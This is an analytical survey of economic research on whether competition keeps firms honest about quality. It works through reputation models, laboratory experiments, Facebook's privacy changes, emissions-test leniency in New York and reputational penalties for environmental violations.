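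In *Competitive Equilibrium and Reputation Under Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Vial (2008) models a competitive market in which everyone can see each firm's past results, such as a school's test scores. A firm with a bad result stays in the market by charging less. Each firm can serve only one customer at a time, so a successful firm can raise its price but cannot grow. Price then follows reputation smoothly, as it did for the monopolist, and competition alone no longer keeps firms trying. Vial restores the incentive as Mailath and Samuelson do, by assuming that a firm's owner may change without customers noticing. Comparison with Hörner's model suggests that rivals help more when customers leave after a failure than when they stay and pay a lower price.

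The evidence on how firms leave markets fits a gradual response better than instant desertion. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*, cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay, which found that sellers became more likely to leave as their reputations worsened. They also cite McDevitt's work on plumbing firms, in which those with worse or shorter records were more likely to close or change their names. In Vial and Zurita's own model, a firm gives up its name when its reputation falls below that of a newcomer, which may take several failures. Firms in this model can't choose how hard to try, so it explains which firms leave but not whether the threat of leaving improves quality.

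Strict punishment also harms good owners. Even careful roasting fails 30 percent of the time, so nearly a third of good owners lose their businesses every month, even after customers have become almost certain that the surviving owners are good. Customers leave an unlucky owner they still trust because another owner is very slightly more likely to be good. Hörner accepts these losses as necessary to keep the other owners careful. He also warns that competition is unlikely to help when customers are poorly informed and firms have only limited and costly control over quality.

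Finally, the model doesn't show how many rivals a market needs. Hörner compares a monopoly with a market of infinitely many firms and doesn't solve the cases in between, so the model gives no reason to expect more effort from ten firms than from five. He says the argument doesn't depend on the number of firms, since cheaper newcomers are enough to discipline an established firm. But with infinitely many stalls, some are always having a good month, whereas two stalls might both produce a bad batch at once and leave their customers with nowhere better to go.

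### Facebook's privacy promises

A useful way to test whether the threat of exit matters would be to study a company that made the same kind of promise before and after its rivals disappeared. Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, argues that Facebook was such a company. Social networks were free when Facebook started in 2004, so they competed on quality, including privacy. Anyone could join MySpace, the early leader, and by default anyone could see a member's profile. Facebook required a university email address and by default showed profiles only to classmates and friends. It also promised not to collect private information using cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a visitor's browser.

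In November 2007, when MySpace still had twice as many users as Facebook, Facebook launched Beacon, which tracked what people read and bought on other companies' websites. A security researcher soon found that Beacon sent information to Facebook even when people clicked "No, Thanks". A petition collected 50,000 signatures within days, and the retailer Overstock withdrew from the programme. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and let people opt out, and the company later abandoned Beacon. In 2009, Facebook promised that users could vote on future changes to its privacy policy.

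In 2010, Facebook introduced a "Like" button that other websites could display. More than 50,000 sites added one of its new features within a week. The button could send Facebook information about visitors to sites that displayed it, but Srinivasan reports that for years the company assured people it would not use the button for commercial tracking. By 2014, Facebook's main competitors had disappeared and Google was closing its own social network, Orkut. Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* recounts that Facebook changed its policy that year to let it use people's activity on other websites to target advertisements. Facebook also abolished the voting procedure.

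Srinivasan concludes that competition had prevented Facebook from tracking people and that its monopoly allowed it to start. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of 2004 with 2014, because when Facebook tried something similar while it still had strong rivals, it had to retreat. But one company's history isn't enough to isolate the effect of monopoly, because other things had changed too. People may have become used to tracking, and Facebook had sold shares to the public, which may have put it under more pressure to raise advertising revenue.

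Facebook's new tracking policy fits the idea of a weakened exit threat better than Holmstrom's argument, which doesn't explain the change because users had no reason to attribute it to bad luck. Leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who stayed, which works like a switching cost and grows as more people join. If few people would leave over the policy, the company didn't need to hide what it was doing.

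*Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (Digitopoly, 2019) questions whether Facebook broke a promise. Its author, an economist who joined Facebook early, did not understand the company's statements about privacy as promises. He still accepts Srinivasan's economic point that people who value privacy are likely to get more of it in a competitive market, and he finds it plausible that Facebook is now under less pressure to provide it. He mainly disagrees about the remedy, because contract and consumer protection law already deal with broken promises and breaking up Facebook might not produce companies that care more about privacy.

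Hazlett (2022), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook Is Too Clever by Half*, disputes that users are worse off. He argues that their data help fund a free service and help advertisers show them things they might want. He cites research by Collis, Brynjolfsson and others which found that Facebook's services are worth more than $500 a year to each user in the United States and Europe. He adds that Apple competes by offering more privacy and that TikTok competes for Facebook's users. These are reasonable objections to calling Facebook a monopoly in 2022, but they apply less to 2014. The value of the service also doesn't show that its terms stayed as good as they would have been with more competition, because people who get $500 of value a year from a service may put up with a lot before they leave.

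The American government's case against Meta, Facebook's owner, did not settle the question either. In November 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a federal court rejected the claim that Facebook and Instagram belong to a separate market for keeping up with friends and family. The government had also argued that the quality of Meta's apps had declined, partly citing surveys that showed users were unhappy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court found that the surveys mainly reflected the tone of press coverage and were not good evidence of quality. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in its summary that the court ruled only that the government had failed to prove a monopoly in 2025, when Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. The court left open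 whether Meta had been a monopoly when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, the period in which Srinivasan says competition stopped protecting users' privacy.

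## How many rivals are enough

Hörner found that the threat of exit can keep firms trying, but he compared only the cases of one firm and infinitely many. Bar-Isaac partly addresses the cases in between with a model that allows any whole number of rivals. In this model, a firm may keep its promises when it has a handful of rivals but break them when it has fewer or many more.

### The range in which honesty pays

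One firm in the model chooses each period whether to supply high or low quality, while its n rivals always supply high quality. Everyone learns at the end of the period which quality the firm supplied. If it has ever supplied low quality, buyers expect low quality from it forever. The firms choose how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells all their output.

The firm stays honest if

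**δ/(1 − δ) × (trusted profit − distrusted profit) > cheating profit − trusted profit**

As in Kranton's model, δ is today's value of a dollar received next period. (Bar-Isaac writes it as r, which usually means the interest rate.) The left side is the future loss from a broken promise, and the right side is the gain from one period of cheating.

The profits depend on the two quality levels, h and l, and on c, the cost of each high-quality unit. Low quality costs nothing. They also depend on σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers substitute one firm's product for another's. It is 0 if the products are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they become alike. The three profits are:

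trusted profit = **h²(1 − c)² / [2(2 + σn)²]**

cheating profit = **h²(2 + σcn)² / [8(2 + σn)²]**

distrusted profit = **½ × [(2l + σl(n − 1) − σh(1 − c)n) / ((2 + σn)(2 − σ))]²**

All three fall as n rises. The distrusted firm eventually stops selling, when the numerator of its formula reaches zero.

In Bar-Isaac's main example, high quality is only slightly better than low (h = 0.8, l = 0.77) and costs 0.02 a unit. The most anyone would pay for a unit is 1. Products are moderately close substitutes (σ = 0.5), and a dollar next period is worth 51 cents today. The table shows what his formulas give for these numbers, multiplied by a million so that the results read like dollar amounts.

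| Rivals | Trusted profit | Distrusted profit | Gain from cheating | Future loss, in today's money | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76,832 | 74,113 | 3,168 | 2,830 | No |
| 1 | 49,172 | 46,859 | 2,541 | 2,408 | No |
| 2 | 34,148 | 32,145 | 2,123 | 2,084 | No |
| 3 | 25,088 | 23,328 | 1,824 | 1,832 | Yes |
| 7 | 10,160 | 8,986 | 1,172 | 1,221 | Yes |
| 25 | 1,462 | 1,015 | 464.6 | 464.9 | Yes |
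| 26 | 1,366 | 935 | 450.1 | 448.4 | No |
| 50 | 422 | 198 | 264 | 233 | No |

Bar-Isaac puts the upper limit at 23 rivals, but his formulas give 25.

A monopolist that loses its customers' trust gives up less than 4 percent of its profit, because they have no other firm to buy from. With seven rivals the firm would give up 12 percent, and with 25 rivals 31 percent, so the first few rivals strengthen its incentive to stay honest. But rivals also increase the gain from cheating relative to profit. Cheating adds 4 percent to a monopolist's profit for the period, 32 percent to that of a firm with 25 rivals and 63 percent to that of a firm with 50. The firm can't lose more than all its profit, but the gain from cheating can grow without limit relative to profit, because the saving on each unit stays the same while the honest margin shrinks towards zero. With enough rivals, the firm therefore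 gains more by cheating than it loses.

The margins in the table are tiny. Honesty's largest advantage over cheating, which occurs with seven rivals, is only $49 for a firm that earns $10,160 a period. Small changes in the assumptions therefore move the limits a long way. If a dollar next period were worth 49 cents today, the firm would cheat however many rivals it had. At 50 cents it would be honest with 7 to 14 rivals, and at 55 cents with 0 to 56. A minimum number of rivals matters only if the value lies between about 50 and 54 cents. The example proves that the relationship can rise and fall, which is all Bar-Isaac claims for it, but it is no reason to think that three is the right number anywhere else.

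How closely the products resemble each other (σ) also matters, and its effect can be even less regular. In another of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm always has five rivals. It is honest if the products are unrelated. According to his formulas, it cheats when σ is from 0.1 to 0.6, is honest at 0.7 and 0.8, and cheats again at 0.9. Closer substitutes make losing a reputation more costly, but they also reduce an honest firm's profit, and which effect is larger changes more than once as σ rises. The number of firms in this market is therefore not enough to predict whether the firm will be honest.

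A firm may even want more competition. Suppose clients don't believe a consultancy's promise to do careful work because they know it could get away with careless work. If some of its partners leave to start a rival, clients can go elsewhere, so the consultancy's promise becomes credible and it can charge for careful work. In one of Bar-Isaac's cases, a firm that can make a credible promise with four rivals but not with three earns about 3 percent more after the fourth enters.

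### When the rivals can cheat too

The table assumes that rivals never cheat. In an appendix, Bar-Isaac drops this assumption and lets every firm choose its quality. The result then depends largely on what buyers expect after one firm breaks its promise. If they keep trusting the other firms, the conditions are the same as before. If they start to expect low quality from everyone, the rivals no longer offer anything better, and the firm that cheated loses much less. In the example with h = 0.8, no number of rivals would then be enough to keep firms honest. In general, extra rivals can't make honesty easier to sustain under this expectation, because they lower profits without giving buyers a better alternative.

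That changes if firms have another reason to be honest that doesn't depend on their sales. Bar-Isaac suggests pride in good work, or the effect on the firm's other products. With one set of numbers from his appendix, his formulas imply that all firms can be honest if each has up to 8 rivals, cannot if each has between 15 and 53, and can again if each has 60 or more. The formulas don't give an answer for the numbers between these ranges. This reverses the pattern in the table. The gain from cheating never disappears, but it shrinks as each firm's sales fall, while the value of pride in the model stays the same. In a very crowded market, pride and the little future business still at stake can therefore together outweigh the gain. But the pride has to be strong. With 60 rivals, it is worth more than five times what an honest firm earns in a period. Pride that strong is easier to imagine in small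 craft workshops than in large companies with outside shareholders.

### Price restraint as a second thing to lose

Bar-Isaac rules out collusion to keep his model simple. Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, make collusion central to their explanation. They study a repeated game in which firms choose price and quality at the same time and buyers discover quality only after using the product. In this game, a few firms can sometimes sustain high quality when neither a monopolist nor a competitive market could.

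A firm with only a few rivals has more to lose by cutting quality. Its customers stop trusting it, as they would in any market, and its rivals may also abandon the unspoken restraint that had kept prices high. Neither a monopolist nor a firm in a crowded market has this restraint to lose. In Dana and Fong's model, quality is therefore highest with an intermediate number of firms, and they find that this result holds under several changes to the model.

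The water-testing laboratories illustrate this, though the numbers here are not from Dana and Fong. A full test costs $1 and a crude one 60 cents, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Each of 1,000 households values a full test at $1.31 and a crude one at 90 cents.

In Rasmusen's version of this example, neither monopoly nor competition produces high quality unless a full test is worth at least $1.32 to households. At $1.31, a monopolist would cheat, and households in a competitive market would choose the crude test at 60 cents.

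Now suppose two laboratories share the households equally and both charge $1.31. Each serves 500 households and earns $155 a year. At worst, one laboratory could cut its price slightly, take all 1,000 households for a year and give them all crude tests. It would earn $710 that year, $555 more than by staying honest. Afterwards, distrust and a price war would leave both laboratories selling crude tests at cost. The cheat would therefore lose its $155 a year, an income worth $3,100. Since that loss exceeds the $555 gain, both laboratories stay honest.

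With more laboratories, each has a smaller market share to protect and more customers to win from rivals. In this example, laboratories stay honest only if there are nine or fewer of them. At an interest rate of 25 percent, they would stay honest only if there were two.

At $1.31, a full test costs the households exactly what it is worth to them, so they gain nothing from buying it, whereas a competitive market would have given them a crude test and left them 30 cents better off. Even at the lowest price that keeps the two laboratories honest, just over $1.04, each household would gain less than 27 cents. A market with few firms can therefore supply high quality and still leave customers worse off than a competitive market would. The balance would be different if people outside the market also benefited from accurate tests, for instance neighbours who draw on the same well.

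Two firms may also discipline each other when quality depends partly on luck. In Rob and Sekiguchi's *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (2001), the firm with the better reputation charges more and sells more until it delivers a poor result. Buyers then move to the other firm, which takes the lead. The penalty is milder than in Hörner's model, where a firm that fails loses all its customers at once, because the demoted firm stays in business at a lower price and can regain the lead if its rival fails.

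### When buyers get a hint before they choose

In all these models, buyers can only infer current quality from the past when they pay. In many markets they also get a hint about current quality, such as a tour of the nursery or a builder's manner on the telephone. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studies how the number of sellers matters when buyers get such a hint and prices are fixed. Prices are often fixed in this way in health care, because insured patients may pay the same charge wherever they go.

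Each seller chooses a quality. The buyer then receives a noisy signal about each seller and picks one of them, or none. In equilibrium all the sellers who make sales choose the same quality, so the one with the best signal is just the luckiest. The buyer still picks that seller. This is no worse for the buyer than picking another, and any other rule would give sellers less reason to provide quality.

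More sellers strengthen this incentive because a seller who cuts quality is less likely to come first in a larger field. An example shows by how much. (It is new, but it satisfies Wolitzky's assumptions.) A patient forms an impression of each of n clinics and scores it between 0 and 1. If a clinic's quality is q, the chance that its score falls below s is

**F(s|q) = s^(1 + q)**

so better clinics tend to score higher. If one clinic chooses quality x while the others choose q, its chance of getting the top score is

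**(1 + x) / [(1 + x) + (n − 1)(1 + q)]**

When n clinics have equal quality q, a small improvement at one of them raises this chance by a proportion of (1 − 1/n)/(1 + q) per unit of quality. The term 1 − 1/n is 0.5 with two clinics, 0.8 with five and almost 1 with very many.

The price is 0.5 and treating a patient costs the clinic q², so its profit on each patient is 0.5 − q². A small improvement raises the cost by 2q per unit of quality. The clinic stops improving when the proportional gain in patients equals the proportional loss of profit on each:

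**(1 − 1/n)/(1 + q) = 2q/(0.5 − q²)**

If treatment of quality q is worth 5q to a patient, it is worth the price only when q is at least 0.10. The table also shows the case where patients value quality less, at 3⅓q, and so need q to be at least 0.15.

| Clinics | Quality if patients need 0.10 | Chance of treatment | Quality if patients need 0.15 | Chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 76% | 0.15 | 46% |
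| 2 | 0.11 | 100% | 0.15 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 0.15 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.16 | 100% |
| Very many | 0.19 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |

More clinics raise quality in some rows and the chance of treatment in others. A patient with only one clinic to choose from knows that it will provide barely acceptable quality, but still has to refuse treatment after a bad impression, because the clinic would have no reason to provide even that much if patients always accepted. With two clinics, each already maintains its quality for fear of losing the patient to the other, so the patient can be less strict and is treated more often. Wolitzky calls this the trust effect because buyers become more willing to buy even though quality is no better.

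The first few sellers bring most of the improvement in quality. Going from two clinics to five achieves nearly two-thirds of the improvement that any number could bring. If patients needed a quality of 0.20, they would stay at home however many clinics there were, because even an unlimited number would not raise quality that high.

Reputation plays no role in this model, because sellers choose once and have no future business to lose. The buyer's glimpse of quality before the sale disciplines them instead, and if it revealed nothing, extra sellers would not help. The fixed price also matters, because it rules out the undercutting by which firms destroy their own premium in Kranton's model.

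Wolitzky also assumes that a seller bears the cost of quality only when it makes a sale. If quality required a fixed outlay, like the yearly calibration of a laboratory's instrument, each additional seller would leave the others with fewer customers to spread it over. He notes that quality would then have to fall towards zero as the number of sellers grew without limit. So having many sellers helps when quality depends on the care taken with each customer, but it may hurt when quality depends on work that a firm does once for all its customers.

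### Four sellers in a laboratory

Unlike historical comparisons, experiments can vary competition while holding everything else fixed. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2016) compared markets in which buyers could choose among four sellers with markets in which they had no choice of seller. An earlier version, *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007), describes the design and results in detail.

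The 288 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 30 periods. In each period a buyer could take a simple item of known quality, which gave the buyer 20 points and the seller 15, or pay a price p for an item of uncertain quality. The seller chose the quality after the sale. A good item gave the buyer 85 − p points and the seller p − 30. A bad one gave the buyer 60 − p and the seller p − 5, so cheating always earned the seller 25 more points. Everyone could see every seller's full record.

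In the "monopoly" markets, a computer randomly assigned each buyer to a seller in every period. In the competitive markets, buyers chose their seller, and a seller nobody chose earned nothing. Sellers set their own prices between 40 and 85 in half the markets of each kind, and the price was fixed at 55 in the other half.

| Market | Average price asked | Buyers who took the uncertain item | Good items among those sold | Buyers who got a good item |
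|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice of seller, free prices | 59.60 | 36% | 60% | 22% |
| No choice of seller, fixed price | 55 | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| Four sellers, free prices | 47.06 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Four sellers, fixed price | 55 | 90% | 94% | 85% |

Letting buyers choose their seller made by far the largest difference. When prices were not fixed, it tripled the share of buyers who got a good item. Sellers were protecting their records and not simply being kind, since quality collapsed at the very end of the game, when a good record had no further use.

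Price competition reversed part of the improvement. One item in five was bad when sellers set their own prices, compared with about one in seventeen when the price was fixed at 55. Buyers got 85 percent of their items of uncertain quality from the cheapest seller and only 58 percent from the one with the best record (often the same seller). Sellers who delivered good items earned no premium for it, and on average charged slightly less than those who delivered bad ones.

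In the second half of the game, the average price was about 41, close to the lowest the rules allowed. An honest sale then earned a seller 11 points, less than the 15 earned from a visitor who took only the simple item. Kranton described this shrinking premium, but it did less damage than her theory would suggest. Until the last two periods, 89 percent of the items sold in the second half were still good. The price floor may have helped by keeping the profit on honest sales above zero, and a seller with a ruined record risked having no customers.

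Here too, buyers earned less when quality was better. Fixing the price at 55 raised competing sellers' earnings by half and cut buyers' earnings by 21 percent. Buyers got more bad items under free prices, but they saved more on the good items than they lost on the bad ones.

### Strangers and regular partners

Bolton, Loebecke and Ockenfels (2008), in *Does Competition Promote Trust and Trustworthiness in Online Trading?*, examined the effect of adding a second seller rather than a fourth. Their working paper, *How Social Reputation Networks Interact with Competition in Anonymous Online Trading* (2008), describes six versions of an online market, each with 36 students. A buyer decides whether to send money, and the seller then decides whether to ship the goods. Both end with 35 tokens if there is no sale and 50 if the seller ships. If the seller keeps the money without shipping, the seller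 ends with 70 and the buyer with none. Buyers always see an accurate record of a seller's past behavior.

In some versions a buyer and seller traded at most once, as strangers usually do on the internet, while in others they could trade repeatedly. In both, buyers had either one seller, a choice of two sellers at a fixed price, or a choice of two sellers who set their own prices. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates.

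| Buyer's situation | Offers that buyers accepted | Orders that sellers shipped | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, one seller | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Strangers, two sellers, fixed price | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| Strangers, two sellers, free prices | 91% | 79% | 78% |
| Partners, one seller | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Partners, two sellers, fixed price | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| Partners, two sellers, free prices | 87% | 78% | 74% |

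Among strangers, a single rival was enough to make sellers much more reliable. Letting the two sellers compete on price undid most of that improvement, because it made honest sales less profitable and increased the extra gain from cheating. At the fixed price, a seller earned 15 tokens more from an honest sale than from no sale, and cheating added another 20. Under price competition, the average sale price was 43 tokens. At that price, an honest sale earned 8 tokens more than no sale, and cheating added 27.

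Sellers behaved differently with regular partners. Those who knew that the same buyer would return shipped 93 percent of orders, even though the buyer could only buy from them or not at all. With a second seller available, the estimated rate was lower. Buyers who could switch did so at 19 percent of their opportunities when the price was fixed and at 42 percent when it was not. Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels argue in *The Impact of Competition and Reputation Feedback Systems on Internet Trading* (2007) that this switching weakened sellers' incentive to be reliable. A seller who expects to lose a customer soon, however it behaves, has less reason to treat that customer well. Rivals therefore help most when customers leave because of a broken promise, and can do harm when customers leave for other reasons.

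The two experiments produced different results on how buyers weigh price against reputation. Huck and colleagues found that buyers went for the lowest price. Bolton and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay about 13 percent more for a seller whose record was better by one shipment. Among strangers, buyers picked a more expensive seller with a better record in 29 percent of purchases and a cheaper one with a worse record in 11 percent.

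The most likely explanation is that a broken promise hurt buyers much less in the four-seller market than in the online one. Once prices in the four-seller market had fallen to 41, a buyer who got a bad item ended up with 19 points, compared with 20 for playing safe, so buyers had little reason to study sellers' records. In the online market, a buyer whose seller kept the money lost everything. Price competition seems to do less harm to reputation when buyers themselves suffer badly from a broken promise.

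Both experiments gave buyers complete and accurate records, so they cannot show how rivals affect sellers whose cheating stays hidden. They also do not test the upper end of Bar-Isaac's range, because no buyer could choose among more than four sellers.

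## Harm to outsiders and blame shared by an industry

In most of the markets considered so far, the person hurt by a broken promise also decides whether to buy again. A household that receives made-up water test results can switch to another firm. But some promises protect people who buy nothing from the firm, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. In other markets, customers want to punish a bad firm but can't tell it from its competitors, so they turn against the whole industry. In both situations, the business a firm loses may be much smaller than the harm it does, and having more rivals can widen that gap.

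### When customers want the promise broken

Vehicle emissions tests protect everyone who breathes the air near a road, but drivers choose which garage tests their cars, and drivers of polluting cars want to pass. Garages are therefore tempted to be lenient to attract customers, just as credit raters are tempted to be lenient with the companies that pay them.

The general condition for honesty is S ≤ q(T − D)/r. When customers prefer a lenient garage, D is larger than T, so the right-hand side is negative. Cheating is then profitable both now and later, and only the law or the owner's conscience can deter it.

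Competitors make this worse because they let customers act on their preference. Suppose each driver brings a garage $1,000 a year in repair profit. A garage with no competitor nearby loses 2 percent of the drivers whose cars it fails, and a garage with a competitor across the road loses 12 percent. On average, passing a dirty car therefore protects $20 of next year's profit for the isolated garage and $120 for the other. Penalties that average $50 for each false pass would deter the isolated garage but not the one with a competitor.

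Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, looked for this effect in New York State, where private garages test cars at prices fixed by the state. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. A test brought in $11 or about $27, depending on the area, while servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost its owner over $2,200 a year. The gross margin on servicing was typically about half. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the following year.

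A garage's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this is roughly one failure in eighty becoming a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors.

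Two comparisons count against the explanation that garages in areas with many competitors simply see cleaner cars. The sample included 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the rules made this easier with cars from model years before 2001. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for those cars by about a quarter of a percentage point but made no difference for newer cars.

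Competition did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars either, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. A firm has less reason to be honest with customers who are unlikely to leave, but in this case it also had less reason to cheat the public on their behalf. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They could not attract drivers with a low introductory price, so leniency was one of the few things they had to offer.

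The effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies estimating that, under an older tailpipe test, garages in California, Mexico and New York passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Giving every garage a local monopoly would probably leave most of that fraud in place.

Competition doesn't always encourage this kind of misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a model to show that misconduct can be avoided in markets with many small firms if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

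### When customers are unaffected

The harm a company causes often doesn't affect its customers. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but the plated metal is as good as before, so the company's customers have no direct reason to leave. T equals D, and the reputational incentive is zero regardless of how many rivals the company has.

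The number of rivals can still affect what a well-meaning owner can afford. If treating the waste costs $5 a job and competition has cut the profit to $3, an owner who treats it loses money. A monopolist making $20 a job could pay for the treatment, but would do so only out of conviction or fear of the law.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, estimated how much reputation companies lose when they violate environmental rules. When news of a violation breaks, the company's market value falls by the future profit that investors expect it to lose. Part of that loss is fines, damages and cleanup costs, and the rest measures lost reputation. If a company worth $1 billion lost $17 million of its value and then paid $17 million in legal costs, investors evidently expected its customers and suppliers to stay.

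According to the investment firm Mirova's summary, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent after a first report of allegations and 1.58 percent after a first report of formal charges. Among the cases with data on penalties, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and compliance or cleanup costs averaged $93.6 million. These costs averaged 2.26 percent of a company's value, more than the 0.62 percent that its shares had lost.

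Legal costs could therefore account for the whole loss, with none of it due to reputation. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained unexplained. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but this doesn't prove that reputation doesn't matter.

By contrast, earlier work by Karpoff and Lott, cited in the 1999 paper, found that lost reputation made up over 90 percent of the penalty for companies that defrauded private parties. The paper also mentions BeechNut's losses after people discovered that its apple juice for infants was coloured sugar water. The parents BeechNut had cheated were its customers, so they could stop buying from it.

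The result for environmental violations has held up. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced it with the original data and again found no significant average reputational penalty in more recent cases. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so the main deterrent had weakened.

### Drivers' response to the BP oil spill

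Customers sometimes punish a company for harming others. In April 2010, an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused a spill of about 206 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, compared BP petrol stations with stations in postcodes where BP had none. In the first month, BP stations' prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, which was up to 18 percent of a typical station's margin. Over the five months before BP sealed the well, the price difference averaged 1.1 cents, and sales to drivers who paid with a company fuel card were 4.2 percent lower.

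Petrol is an almost ideal product to boycott because drivers can usually buy much the same fuel at another station nearby. Even so, most customers stayed, and prices recovered by the end of the year, although fuel-card sales remained depressed.

BP had also advertised its concern for the environment from 2000 to 2008 under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell less where BP had advertised more, and that this protection was strongest in areas with many hybrid cars and other signs of environmental concern. This is the opposite of what we would expect if brand names work as collateral, as Klein and Leffler suggest, because the spending on advertising should then have given BP more to lose.

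BP might have advertised most where people already liked it. To check for this, Barrage and colleagues used the fact that political campaigns crowd out other advertising, which left BP less room to advertise in places with more elections, whatever drivers there thought of the company. They found the same pattern. They suggest that the campaign may have persuaded people to blame the disaster on bad luck rather than negligence, though the official commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors. A company has less reason to protect outsiders if it can advertise that it does so without actually doing it.

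### When buyers blame the whole industry

Shareholders in other oil and gas companies also lost money after the BP oil spill. In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace (2017) found that, among companies drilling in American waters, shareholders lost less in those that had disclosed more about their environmental practices. Some of the losses may have reflected fear of new regulation rather than distrust. Customers can spread blame too. Nosko and Tadelis found that people who have a bad experience with one seller on an online marketplace such as eBay are less likely to use that marketplace again.

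Klein and Leffler's buyers always know which firm made what they bought. When buyers do not know, or do not distinguish, the firms have a shared reputation, and each bears only part of the damage it does to that reputation. Suppose a public office arranges water tests and sends out the results without naming the laboratory. Inventing a result saves a laboratory $1. It also lowers what households will pay for anyone's tests, which costs all the laboratories together $6 in future profit. Each laboratory bears this loss in proportion to its market share. If S is the saving and L is the total loss, a laboratory stays honest when

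**S ≤ L × market share**

With n equal firms, the right-hand side is L/n.

| Laboratories | HHI | Loss to the one that cheats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $6.00 | Honest |
| 4 equal | 2,500 | $1.50 | All honest |
| 10 equal | 1,000 | $0.60 | All cheat |
| 1 with 70%, 3 with 10% each | 5,200 | $4.20 for the large one, $0.60 for each small one | Only the large one is honest |

Concentration helps here, even though it leaves customers with no better alternative, because a firm with a larger market share bears more of the damage it causes. Although the HHI is a poor guide to the terms of the general condition, in this example the HHI divided by 10,000 is exactly the fraction of the loss that falls on the laboratory responsible, averaged over all the tests sold. This average can mislead, since the market with one dominant laboratory has twice the HHI of the market with four equal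 ones, yet three in ten of its tests are invented because the small laboratories rely on the large one's good reputation.

McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, build this idea into a full model. Buyers of brie or Washington apples rarely know which farm produced them, and packers may mix tomatoes from many farms before anyone checks their quality. Each firm in the model chooses how much to produce and how good to make it, and the price depends on total output and average quality. A firm with 1/n of the sales raises the average by only 1/n of any improvement it makes. It therefore stops improving its product when

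**(increase in price from a little more average quality) / n = increase in cost per unit**

In a hypothetical example, n equal dairies sell cheese under one regional name. If average quality is k and the dairies sell Q thousand cheeses a year in total, buyers pay 4 − Q + 6 ln(1 + k) dollars for each cheese. A cheese of quality k costs k²/2 dollars to make. Each dairy then chooses the quality at which 6/(n(1 + k)) equals k.

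| Dairies | Quality (k) | Cheeses sold | Total gain to buyers and dairies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4,300 | $27,700 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5,400 | $29,600 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5,700 | $27,500 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5,600 | $19,600 |
| Very many | 0 | 4,000 | $8,000 |

Quality falls with every new dairy. A second dairy still does more good than harm, because a monopolist makes too few cheeses. After that, the loss of quality outweighs the benefit of competition, and eventually the dairies sell fewer cheeses because people no longer want them. More generally, McQuade and colleagues think that ending a monopoly is likely to help, but that beyond some point further competition probably does harm.

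In McQuade and colleagues' model, a label showing the country of origin raises quality without greater concentration, since each exporter then shares its name with fewer firms. A minimum quality standard also helps. Congress, worried about the declining reputation of American meat abroad, sent inspectors in 1891 to every slaughterhouse that prepared meat for export. Competition authorities may see such standards as a way of restricting supply, and the U.S. Department of Justice opposed one for Michigan tart cherries partly on those grounds. But McQuade and colleagues show that raising a standard that is still too low increases output if the value buyers place on quality doesn't depend on how much the industry sells.

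### When one scandal ruins everyone

Dividing by n assumes that buyers judge each firm by the industry average. They may instead abandon the whole industry after a single scandal, and the firm responsible then loses as much as it would have if buyers had judged it separately. Honesty can still be harder to sustain, because a careful firm may lose its business through another firm's carelessness.

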